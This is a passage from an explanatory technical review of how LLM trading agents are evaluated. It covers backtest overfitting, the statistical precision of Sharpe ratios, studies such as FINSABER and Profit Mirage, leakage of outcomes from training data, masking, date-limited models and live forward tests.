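1. Run all N versions of the strategy over the same dates. Put the returns in a table with one row per day and one column per version.
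2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, each covering consecutive days.
3. List every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.
4. For each way, find the version with the highest Sharpe ratio in the chosen half. Then find its rank r in the other half, where 1 is the worst and N the best.
5. Compute ω = r/(N + 1) and λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)). A negative λ means that the chosen version ranked below the median. The PBO is the share of cases in which λ is negative.

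Here is a hypothetical example with three versions and four blocks, using profit in dollars instead of the Sharpe ratio:

| Version | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 12 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Z | −1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

X looks best over the full year. The developer can choose two of the four quarters for selecting a strategy in six ways. In the three that include quarter 1, X wins and then comes last in the other two quarters. If the developer uses quarters 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, Z wins and then comes last. With quarters 2 and 4, Y wins and then comes second. The winner comes last in five of the six cases, so the PBO is 5/6, or 83%. X earned most of its profit in quarter 1, so its lead depends on whether that quarter is included.

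In a more realistic demonstration, Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 random daily prices and tested 8,800 rules for trading on particular days of the month. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and by a standard test, the chance that its true value was below zero was less than 1%. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 55%, which correctly suggested that the choice was worthless. They then added a real monthly pattern to another random series. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%. Choosing a PBO threshold still takes judgement, because the customary 5% cutoff mentioned in the paper would have rejected the real pattern too.

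The method works only if the researcher includes every version tried, because leaving out failures makes the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) too low. It cannot detect wrong trading costs or leaked information. If all the versions are about equally good, the PBO can be high even though any of them would be a sound choice.

Backtesting LLM agents can also be expensive. Li and colleagues paid $198 in model fees to backtest one agent, FinAgent, on one set of shares with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. At that price, 100 versions would cost nearly $20,000, which a trading firm could easily afford but many academic groups could not.

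### How precise is a Sharpe ratio?

Even without data snooping, a short test gives a very imprecise Sharpe ratio. For a strategy measured over y years with q returns a year, Bailey and colleagues give the approximate standard error of the annualised ratio, SR, as

√((1 + SR²/(2q))/y).

An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from 120 daily returns has a standard error of about √(252/120), or 1.45, where 252 is the approximate number of trading days in a year. If an agent's measured ratio is 1, the 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to 3.8. This approximation works unless the ratio is very high. It assumes independent, normally distributed returns, and the true error may be larger when volatile days cluster.

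| Length of test | Standard error | Expected best of ten strategies with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| 43 trading days | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 3 months (61 trading days) | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 120 trading days | 1.45 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 years | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Distinguishing a true annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 from zero by two standard errors takes about four years of data. According to Li and colleagues, the original tests of FinMem and FinAgent lasted six months, and the original test of TradingAgents lasted three.

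Comparing two agents on the same shares is more precise, because they share much of the same luck. If their daily returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference between two modest Sharpe ratios over y years is roughly √(2(1 − ρ)/y). With ρ = 0.9 and 120 trading days, the standard error is 0.65, so a difference would still need to exceed about 1.3 to be convincing.

### Two decades of trading with FinMem and FinAgent

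FINSABER, published at the KDD 2026 data-mining conference, addresses most of these problems. Li and colleagues used it to test FinMem and FinAgent, two LLM agents whose code is public. FinMem has a layered memory of past information, and FinAgent can use a range of tools and types of data. Each day, each agent decides whether to buy, sell or hold a single stock.

A repeat of FinMem's original test, which ran from October 2022 to April 2023, included broker's commissions. FinMem's developers had reported a return of 61.8% on Tesla, but the repeat returned 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. On Microsoft, they had reported a gain of 23.3%, but the repeat lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini thus turned a profit on Microsoft into a loss, although six months on one share is too short to show which model is better.

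The main test covered 2004 to 2024 and used GPT-4o-mini. To avoid hand-picking shares, Li and colleagues selected them afresh each year using several methods, including random selection and momentum, which favours shares that have recently risen. Random selection alone covered 91 different shares. They compared the agents with buying and holding the same shares and with simple trading rules and forecasts.

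They also labelled each calendar year by the change in the S&P 500 from the first trading day's close to the last. A rise of at least 20% made it a bull year, a fall of at least 20% a bear year, and anything else a sideways year. The average Sharpe ratios were:

| Strategy | Random shares, all years | Momentum shares, all years | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
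| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 | −0.19 | −0.97 |

ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that forecasts a price from its own recent changes, scored 0.26 on the random shares and 0.54 on the momentum shares. It had a positive ratio in all three regimes. Buy and hold's lead over both agents was statistically significant under every selection method for which the paper reports a test. The p-values are as low as 0.000003, but they probably overstate the certainty because shares held in the same year rise and fall together.

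FinAgent had the highest annual return on the momentum shares, at 14.0%. Its estimated alpha on those shares was 6.6%, but with a p-value of 0.35, the estimate is too uncertain to establish skill or rule it out.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. Caution alone doesn't explain the low Sharpe ratios in bull years. Keeping half a portfolio in cash earning the risk-free rate halves both the excess return and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same. Bad timing and trading costs are likely causes too. FinMem spent five to nine times as much on commissions as FinAgent, relative to its trading.

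Because the test is long, its main finding does not depend on one favourable period, as a short test's might. However, the finding covers only two agents on GPT-4o-mini, and much stronger models are available in late 2026. The paper also argues that larger models do not reliably trade better, but it directly compares GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini only for FinMem, on four shares over six months.

### How many bear years were there?

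The figures for bear years may come from 2008 alone, when the S&P 500 fell by far more than 20%. The only other candidate is 2022, but its loss between the first and last closes appears to be slightly under the 20% threshold. The bear-market charts in the paper's appendix also show only 2008.

If each of the three selection methods chose five shares, the bear-year averages are based on about 15 results, all from the same twelve months. That is too little data to distinguish FinAgent's −0.38 from buy and hold's −0.28. FinMem's −0.97 looks worse, but it comes from a single crisis, so it can't establish that FinMem generally does badly in bear markets.

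The rule has other odd effects. The market crashed in early 2020 but recovered and ended the year higher, so the crash counts as part of a sideways year. The appendix also labels 2009 a sideways year, although shares recovered strongly. Defining a bear market as a fall of 20% from a peak, whatever the dates, would add the falls of 2020 and 2022, raising the number of episodes from one to three, which is still few.

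When tested on 2008 data, FinMem had a drawdown of nearly 75% on shares of Deere, a maker of farm machinery, compared with about 50% for the S&P 500. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent amplified its losses. But a single share often falls further than the index, so the relevant comparison is with holding Deere throughout.

### News signals during the tariff shock of 2025

Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, studied a different combination, in which an LLM reads the news and a reinforcement learning policy trades. For each company and day, the LLM, Qwen3 235B, turned news and company filings into numbers, such as a sentiment score from −1 to 1. Yang trained the policy on these numbers and on prices from 2023 and 2024, and tested it on the first half of 2025, when tariffs disrupted markets, and on the calmer second half.

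| Inputs to the policy | Sharpe ratio, January–June 2025 | Sharpe ratio, July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and technical indicators | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| The same plus LLM news features | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| The same plus macroeconomic features | −0.01 | 1.10 |
| The same plus both | −0.27 | 1.04 |

In Yang's interpretation, the news features carried a real signal, but the shock changed how that signal related to returns, so the policy traded on noise. This would be a change in P(y|x). Macroeconomic features, such as the VIX and interest rates, could instead indicate when the policy should be cautious.

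The evidence that the signal was real is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract claims an information coefficient (the rank correlation between a feature and later returns) above 0.15 on held-out data. The matching figures in the paper's results, 0.177 and 0.233, come from the training period and are the average coefficient divided by its standard deviation. The average coefficients were between 0.01 and 0.04.

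Yang also used an automated search to choose the wording of the LLM's prompt, tuning it on returns from January 2025, which was inside the shock period. In February, the only month reserved for checking the prompt, the ratio was slightly negative (−0.044). The features may have predicted very little in either half of the year.

The trading results are also uncertain. Yang averaged five training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting point for training. With prices alone, one run had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 in the first half of 2025, while the five-run average was 0.01. The choice of seed therefore affected the results more than the news features did.

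Averaging across seeds reduces this kind of luck, but all five runs traded through the same 120 days. The news features lowered the ratio by 0.42, well within the error of 0.65 calculated above for two closely correlated agents, and no difference from the price-only policy in that half was statistically significant. The test also covered only 20 large US companies and an index fund.

Yang's recommendation to test in several market regimes, including a period of stress, is sensible because a test on the second half of 2025 alone would have made the news features look helpful.

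### Five minimum standards

Nguyen and Pham reviewed LLM trading systems and proposed five minimum standards for testing them. The right-hand column applies the standards to FINSABER's main test.

| Standard | Requirement | FINSABER's main test |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination control | Test on dates after the model's training, or check separately for memorised outcomes | Not met |
| Point-in-time universe | Use the shares that were in the index on each date | Met |
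| Rolling windows | Report results and their variance over several separate periods | Largely met |
| Returns after costs | Include commissions, half the gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect of the agent's own orders on the price | Partly met, with commissions |
| Regime coverage | Test in several regimes or under deliberate stress | Met, but apparently with one bear year |

Li and colleagues acknowledge the contamination problem but argue that the LLM agents' poor results are still informative, because memorised outcomes would have helped the agents. This is reasonable for a negative finding, but it would not have supported a positive one, since memorisation could have explained good results.

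None of the eight systems that Nguyen and Pham scored met more than two of the standards. Trading costs alone can determine the outcome. An agent that pays 0.1% to 0.2% to buy and sell its whole portfolio every trading day loses 25 to 50 percentage points of annual return.

Nguyen and Pham's most striking example is TradingAgents, whose developers reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon from January to March 2024. Nguyen and Pham attribute these ratios to rallies in the three shares, but that can't be the full explanation because Apple's share price fell over the quarter. Sampling error isn't an obvious explanation either, since 5.60 is more than two and a half standard errors above zero even for a three-month test.

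But the standard error accounts only for luck under stable conditions, not for the effects of market changes. The hypothetical agent in the first section had a ratio of 3.9 after three months and 0.66 after six.

They also write, incorrectly, that FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss when FINSABER re-tested it. Li and colleagues took the loss from an earlier paper on a rival agent, FinCon. The test in that paper covered a period two months longer, so the reversal may reflect both the extra months and differences in how the two research groups ran FinMem.

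For LLM agents, the first and last standards conflict, because the months since the knowledge cutoff may contain only one market regime and the model may have memorised earlier regimes. A policy trained only on market data doesn't have this problem, because its developer can retrain it without data from a given crisis.

### A crisis unlike those in the record

A backtest is most useful for ruling agents out. If an agent loses far more than its limits allow in a replay of 2008, that is good reason not to trust it in a similar crisis, even without any assumptions about new kinds of crisis.

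Passing a test on past market data is harder to interpret than failing one. For a reinforcement learning policy, the best available test is to leave one crisis out of the training data, measure how the policy performs in it, and repeat for each crisis in the record. The sample size is the number of crises, however many days or shares each one contains.

If an agent would fail in a fraction p of crises, its chance of passing n independent crises is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 95% confidence level, an agent that passes three could still fail in up to 63% of crises. Han and Lin's data from 2012 to 2025 contained 13 episodes of market stress, and passing all of them would lower that limit only to 21%.

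Even this calculation assumes that the next crisis comes from the same population as the previous ones. Bailey and colleagues say their method cannot account for a structural break outside the dataset, because all the data then belongs to the old regime. Rolling windows and regime splits have the same limit, because they only rearrange the existing data.

If a developer cut the oil prices from 1983 to 2019 into 16 blocks and tested an agent on all 12,870 combinations of eight blocks, none of the tests would include a negative price. Before April 2020, testing an agent on negative oil prices would have required made-up data.

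## Is the agent reasoning or remembering?

Replaying a past crisis tests an LLM agent on unfamiliar conditions only if the model does not know how the crisis ended. LLMs can recall share prices and market moves from before their knowledge cutoff, so a good backtest result may reflect memory instead of judgement. The evidence that LLMs recall this data is good, but the evidence that recall makes agents trade better is mixed. Researchers can hide names and dates, alter the inputs, or use models trained only on old text. Each remedy has drawbacks. For example, hiding names can change how much risk an agent takes.

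### How memory enters a backtest

At each step of a backtest, the agent should use only information that existed on the simulated date. Using later information is look-ahead leakage. An LLM's training text runs up to its knowledge cutoff, whatever date the backtest simulates. If a model with an October 2023 cutoff trades in a simulated March 2022, its training text may include 19 months of later articles. An article explaining why technology shares fell in 2022 reveals the outcome, even if it never mentions the share or day being tested.

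*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this recall directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it market data, how individual US shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction. For moves after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

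Even partial memory of an outcome can distort a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a contaminated forecast as a mixture, (1 − w) times the honest forecast plus w times the true outcome. If an honest forecast gives a share a 50% chance of rising and it rises, the squared error is 0.25. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 75% and the error falls by three quarters, to 0.0625. In general, the error falls by a fraction w(2 − w).

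The reduction is largest when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. Famous crashes usually meet both conditions, so backtests on them are probably among the most distorted. The formula applies to forecasts, but not necessarily to trading profits.

### Four experiments on leakage

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, looked for leakage in trading agents in four ways.

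In the first test, five published agent designs ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the last two quarters of 2024. The market rose by 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

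In the second experiment, the researchers chose 30 important dates between January 2022 and June 2023 for each of ten large US companies and changed the news, prices or indicators the agents received. TradingAgents kept 69% of its predictions and FinMem kept 82%, with the other three designs in between.

The third asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 2,000 questions about the same 18 months. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on share prices to 93% on how the market had reacted to events. When asked for Microsoft's highest price on 8 November 2022, GPT-4o answered $243.90, and the correct figure was $243.74. The scoring was sometimes generous. GPT-4o earned a full point for naming Walmart as the best performer in the S&P 500 on a day when the best was Newmont, because the rule accepted several shares near the top. But so many accurate prices on given dates are hard to explain without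 memory.

Finally, they fine-tuned two small open models on news and prices for 30 Dow Jones shares from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which was within the training period. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55% to 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On unseen data, accuracy fell by about a fifth of its earlier level. This is the only one of the four experiments that changed a model's training, so it is the most direct evidence that training on a period raises scores for that period. It cannot show how large the effect is in ordinary models, where the same facts are scattered through far more text.

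### Prediction consistency and its companions

Li, Zeng and colleagues used three measures for the altered inputs:

- **Prediction consistency** is the share of predictions that stay the same after the alteration.
- **Confidence invariance** covers only the unchanged predictions. It is 1 minus the average absolute change in the agent's confidence.
- **The input dependency score** is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's probabilities before and after. For each case this is Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the original probability of an outcome and q the new one. It is zero if nothing changes.

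In this hypothetical example, an agent predicts whether a share will rise or fall:

| Altered input | Chance of a rise, before | Chance of a rise, after | Prediction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival replaces its chairman | 80% | 80% | Unchanged | 0 |
| Revenue slightly below expectations | 70% | 60% | Unchanged | 0.02 |
| Revenue far below expectations | 90% | 70% | Unchanged | 0.12 |
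| A regulator bans the main product | 80% | 30% | Changed | 0.53 |

Three of four predictions stayed the same, so prediction consistency is 75%. Confidence in those three fell by 0, 10 and 20 percentage points, which gives a confidence invariance of 0.90. The input dependency score is the average of the last column, about 0.17.

*Profit Mirage* treats high consistency, high invariance and low dependency as signs of memorisation, but prediction consistency does not distinguish between rightly and wrongly ignoring a change. The agent in the example looks bad by this measure, with a prediction consistency in the middle of the range for the five real designs. Yet it was right not to react to the rival's chairman, and arguably right not to react to the small revenue miss. Its only clear failure was on the large revenue miss.

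The published cases have the same problem. For Nvidia in May 2022, the researchers cut the reported revenue from $8.29 billion to $7.64 billion and described it as below expectations, which should make most analysts more pessimistic. For Apple in January 2023, they turned a gain for the technology sector into a loss but left Apple's own data alone, so keeping the prediction could be reasonable. For Tesla in October 2022, they replaced a rising five-day price series with a falling one but also made MACD, a momentum indicator, less discouraging by raising it from −18.26 to −0.93.

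An agent can also be consistent because it has a strong default. An agent that ignored its inputs and randomly chose "hold" 80% of the time and "buy" and "sell" 10% each would repeat its prediction in 66% of cases, even if it remembered nothing.

A better version of the test would state in advance which alterations should change the decision, and in which direction. It would also repeat each unaltered prompt to measure random variation, and include events from after the cutoff. If the agent's decisions were just as consistent on those events, memory could not explain the consistency. *Profit Mirage* used only events from before the cutoff.

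### Why a fall after the cutoff is ambiguous

The comparison of 2021 with 2024 uses only one pair of half-year periods. By the formula in the previous section, a modest Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4 over half a year, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. A single agent's ratio could therefore easily fall from 2 to 1 by chance. All five agents declined, but they used the same model and traded in the same two periods, so their results are far from independent. Even with similar market returns, the periods may also have differed in volatility or in which assets did best.

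Other results in the same paper conflict with its claim that returns collapse to "a statistical zero" after the cutoff. From July 2024 to June 2025, three designs that divide the work among several agents (TradingAgents, HedgeAgents and FinRobot), also using GPT-4o, each beat buying and holding on all six assets tested. This suggests that the agents' earlier profits did not all come from memory, but it is not good evidence of skill, because the test covered only one year and the assets included Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin.

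Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, a pattern that auditors usually read as leakage. The likely cause is that a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and its knowledge then becomes outdated. GPT-4o's knowledge was about a year old in late 2024, which could explain part of the fall in *Profit Mirage*.

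They also prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from recency, however many questions the test includes. A researcher needs an outside reference, such as a control model with an older cutoff. Suppose an agent's error rises by 0.06 between questions from before its cutoff and questions from after it, while the control's error rises by 0.04 between the same two sets. The control could not have memorised either set, so its 0.04 rise estimates the effect of recency and difficulty, and the remaining 0.02 is leakage. This assumes that staleness affects both models equally. A weak control may have little recent knowledge to lose, which would make the leakage look larger than it is.

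Another method is to check for a sudden rise in error exactly at the cutoff, because error should rise gradually if there is no leakage. Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to leading models and found one such sign of leakage. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs for five models that the simple comparison would have flagged. This kind of test can miss leakage because text about an event may enter the training data late.

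### Hiding names and dates

KTD-Fin, the benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing*, uses masking, which hides the clues that would let a model recognise the episode. It has four levels:

| Level | Share codes | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real |
| Stock-blind | Aliases such as "asset_0042" | Real |
| Date-blind | Real | Day numbers |
| Blinded | Aliases | Day numbers |

The test software translates the aliases whenever the agent requests data, so a blinded agent never receives a real code or date. The returns and volatilities are calculated from the real prices at every level.

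The agents received only price and volume data. With real stock codes, Step-3.5-Flash described Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", which it could not have learned from that data. With aliases, it wrote only about returns, volatility and drawdowns, though stated reasons like these may not match what drives a decision. Real codes alone can also trigger trades. In a further test, the model received no market data, only a list of shares and its account balance. It traded when the list used real codes, for a median return of −0.16%, and kept everything in cash when the list used aliases.

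With research tools available, masking made little difference to this model's returns. The median was −2.11% with names and −1.83% without, over windows of about 43 trading days. Three other models did slightly better with names:

| Model | Median return, named | Median return, masked | Yearly turnover, named | Yearly turnover, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | 26.7 | 29.9 |
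| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | 21.4 | 73.5 |

Turnover counts purchases and sales as multiples of the portfolio's value. Trading costs were 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales, so Claude Opus 4.7's extra turnover would have lowered its return by about 0.9 percentage points over 43 days. That is most of its loss from masking, so for this model the gap may have little to do with remembered outcomes. Turnover hardly changed for the other two models, and their gaps could reflect memory, legitimate knowledge of the companies, or chance.

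### Can a model see through the mask?

The researchers tested the mask by giving ten LLMs the masked data for 200 share-date pairs and asking them to identify both the share and the date. No model named the right share on its first guess more than 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. At most 1.5% of answers included the right share among five guesses and a date within seven trading days of the correct one. The researchers therefore treat blinded runs as nearly free of memory.

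Dates were easier to recover than that combined figure suggests. GLM-5.1 placed the date within seven trading days in 16.0% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14.7%, against 1.9% by chance. In a crisis test, identifying the date matters more than identifying the share, because an agent that recognises late February 2020 can sell everything on that basis alone. A market-wide crash also has a more recognisable pattern than an ordinary week, so the mask is likely to be weakest in the periods that matter most for testing robustness.

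### Market, style and stock selection

Removing memory still leaves the question of where an agent's return came from. KTD-Fin answers it with a regression across all the shares on each day. The regression splits returns into a part common to the market, a part due to nine style characteristics such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder. Weighting these by the agent's holdings gives its return from the market, from style and from stock selection. The results below are for blinded agents trading from January 2024 to April 2026, for four of the ten models:

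| Model | Total | Market | Style | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3% | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8% | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9% | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7% | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% |

The market and style parts were positive for all ten models, and stock selection was negative for nine. Small differences, such as +0.2% versus −0.7%, mean little in a single market and period. Larger differences seem related to heavy trading. The four models with the worst selection results had an annual turnover of 73 to 101 times the portfolio's value, compared with 14 to 44 times for the other six.

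Conventional forecasting models, which have no memory of text, provide a comparison for the LLM agents. The researchers fitted 18 of these models to Chinese share data from before 2024. Fourteen beat the index over the test period, compared with five of the ten LLM agents.

### What real names changed in US tests

Wang repeated the comparison on 56 large US shares during the crash and rebound of 2020, the bear market of 2022, and January to November 2026. The study covers 91 runs of six models. For the masked runs, Wang replaced share codes and dates, rescaled each share's price to start at 100, and hid the names of companies, well-known executives and products that appeared in headlines.

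In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether names were masked, the run with visible names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average. Its beta was 0.21 higher on average, and higher in 38 of the 43 pairs. Seeing the names therefore mostly changed how much the agents invested.

The results for GPT-5.6 Luna make this clearer. They are averages of six runs, calculated from Wang's list of individual results. Alpha is in percentage points a year, and an S&P 500 fund represents the market.

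| Period | Market return | Return, masked | Return, named | Beta, masked | Beta, named | Alpha, masked | Alpha, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% | +14.4% | 0.30 | 0.71 | −8.4 | −1.7 |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −3.7% | −9.7% | 0.29 | 0.56 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| 2026 | +12.1% | +7.8% | +9.1% | 0.35 | 0.73 | +3.5 | +0.6 |

Including company names in the data roughly doubled the model's market exposure in every period, including the one when the market fell. If the model had acted on its memory of 2022, it should have held less stock. A plausible explanation is that familiar names make it more willing to invest. In a separate test, adding names to the same data did not improve the model's 20-day forecasts, even though it could recall many of the outcomes when asked.

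Memory may still have a small effect on stock picking. Luna's average alpha was higher with names in 2020 and 2022, which its training data covered, and lower with names in 2026, most of which came after its cutoff. Leakage would produce this pattern. But Gemini 3.5 Flash had a higher alpha with names in 2022 and a lower one in 2020, and the alpha of a single run typically has a standard error of about seven percentage points a year. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, with or without names, but that does not rule out modest skill or a modest benefit from memory.

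Masked agents also traded the 2020 crash as if they did not know what would happen. They cut their average share in stocks from 69% at the February peak to 14% on 23 March, the day the market bottomed. By the end of June, when prices had largely recovered, they had raised it only to 42%.

Wang's news experiments support the objection to prediction consistency. In 18 masked runs, Wang swapped each company's headlines with another company's. Returns were 2.2 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +1.1. The news score in the agents' prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the following week's returns relative to the market, so even the correct headlines would have helped little. An auditor might suspect memory if an agent did about as well with the wrong company's news, but that result can also occur because the news was uninformative.

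These findings are more reassuring than those of *Profit Mirage*, and they come from much newer models. The tasks also differ. Remembering that a share fell in May 2022 may help an agent predict that one share, but help less when the agent manages a portfolio of up to ten shares and decides once a week.

### Leaks in the test software

Masking does not remove future information that the test software supplies. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. close also receives headlines from that evening. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. On 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date. It lost 0.067% per trade when headlines were released at their publication time and trades were made at the next morning's opening price.

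To detect leaks of future information, Wang's software picks a cutoff day and replaces all later prices and headlines with random ones. It then replays the agent's recorded orders. If anything the agent received up to the cutoff day changes, future information must have leaked. The replay does not call the LLM again, so it costs little.

Wang then planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, or 48 in all:

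- headlines matched by calendar date
- the next day's return added to the agent's data
- headline times set four hours early
- some headlines dated three days early

With three cut days at fixed points in each period, the check missed 12 of the 48 leaks. All 12 lasted a day or less and were in the 2026 runs. The agents made decisions only at every fifth market close, and none of the three cut days in 2026 was a decision day. When Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unmodified software.

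This could easily happen in other years. If an agent decides every fifth day and three cut days fall at random, all three will miss a decision day about 51% of the time (0.8³). A check must therefore cover the days on which the agent trades. The model's memory must be tested separately, because the replay covers only the data sent to the model, not what it had already learned.

### Models that stop at a given year

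The most thorough way to stop a model from remembering the test period is to train it only on text from before that period. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers selected web pages by the date a crawler collected them, so any page collected after the cutoff was excluded.

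A second stage of training taught the models to follow instructions. People or recent LLMs wrote the existing instruction data, so it might have leaked later knowledge. The researchers therefore had a recent LLM turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a list of function words. A small leak is still possible because another recent LLM chose the documents and might have favoured topics that later became important.

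They asked the models whether 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. They then simulated buying the shares with good headlines and selling short those with bad ones. The Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's headlines were classified by the model with the previous year's training cutoff, and 3.65 when the 2024 model classified all of them. For PIT, a similar series of models with 4 billion parameters, the same change raised the ratio from 3.37 to 3.52.

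A regression separated the clean model's signal from the extra signal in the 2024 model. A one-standard-deviation increase in the extra signal went with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher, a highly significant result. Leakage thus raised the measured performance, but most of it remained without leakage. The high Sharpe ratios are still doubtful evidence of achievable profit, because daily trading on headlines is expensive. Wang found that a trading cost of 0.027% per side would eliminate the gain from a similar signal.

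Date-limited models are less capable. The DatedGPT models score between 23% and 24% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. They can classify a headline, but they probably could not run an agent that uses tools and manages a portfolio. Training one takes about 2,000 GPU hours, which many research groups can afford, but training a series of models as capable as a current commercial LLM would cost far more.

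*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, another date-limited series, which includes a model with a 1999 cutoff. Its developers acknowledge the weaker performance and offer the series as a conservative reference for measuring leakage in other models of similar size. That use is realistic, but a small model is a risky control for a large one, for the reason Zhang and Stadie give.

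### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Names and dates that trigger recall | Recognition of a famous price pattern | Legitimate knowledge, and possibly the agent's normal behaviour |
| Counterfactual inputs | The match between the remembered outcome and the data | Habits and general lessons learned from later events | Someone must decide what the right response would be |
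| Date-limited training | Knowledge of later events, if the dates are reliable | Leaks in the test software | A much weaker model, retrained for each cutoff |

A developer can test the model that will trade with both masking and counterfactual inputs. Testing a date-limited model only gives an estimate of how much memory might matter, because it is a different model.

Training an agent to do well on a leakage measure is also risky. Li, Zeng and colleagues propose FactFin, in which an LLM writes trading code and a search favours code with low prediction consistency. FactFin's consistency was 24% to 34%, far below that of other systems. But a rule that reacted to every random price movement could also score low, so the measure no longer provides independent evidence. Trading code does have an advantage, since it cannot recall anything while it runs, but the LLM that wrote it may have remembered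 which rules worked in the past.

Masking can remove knowledge that an agent needs in a crisis. Suppose an agent held the May 2020 oil contract in a masked test. With the dates hidden, it might not know that the contract was about to expire. With place names hidden, it could not connect a report of full storage tanks to Cushing, where it would have to take delivery. A trader in April 2020 could have used both facts without knowing the future. An agent that failed this test might be poor at reasoning, or it might have lacked the information.

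Masking also creates a condition that a deployed agent will rarely face, since it will nearly always know which company it is trading. The tests above suggest that names affect its behaviour. In the 2022 bear market, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 3.7% on average in masked runs and 9.7% in named ones, mainly because it held more stock when it knew the names. A developer who relied on the masked result would have underestimated the named agent's loss by more than half.

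## What do tests on live markets add?

A forward test runs an agent on market data from after its model was trained, often in real time. The model cannot have memorised these prices, so recall cannot explain a good result. However, the main published tests last between two weeks and four months, so they are unlikely to include a crisis. Their results against passive investing are mixed and vary with the market, the list of assets and chance.

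### Live trading and recent replays

Before a live test, researchers fix the model, its instructions, its tools and the baseline. Each time the agent must decide, software sends it the latest prices and news, records its order, and fills it at a market price. The account is usually simulated, a practice traders call paper trading.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) built DeepFund, an early live test described in *Time Travel is Cheating*, because in backtests a model can "time travel" by using training data from after the simulated trading date. Live trading also prevents the test software from leaking future information, such as the next day's headlines, because that information doesn't exist yet. Both protections depend on recording each decision when it is made. If the software breaks down and researchers run the missed days later, they are replaying past data, so neither protection is guaranteed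 for those days.

Replaying a recent period prevents a model from relying on memory only if the period falls after the model's training cutoff. StockBench replays March to June 2025. Wang lists the cutoffs of six models in use in 2026, and four are in July 2025 or later, so those models' training data may cover the entire StockBench period. The other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash (January 2025) and Llama 3.2 3B (December 2023), could still be tested on StockBench without this problem.

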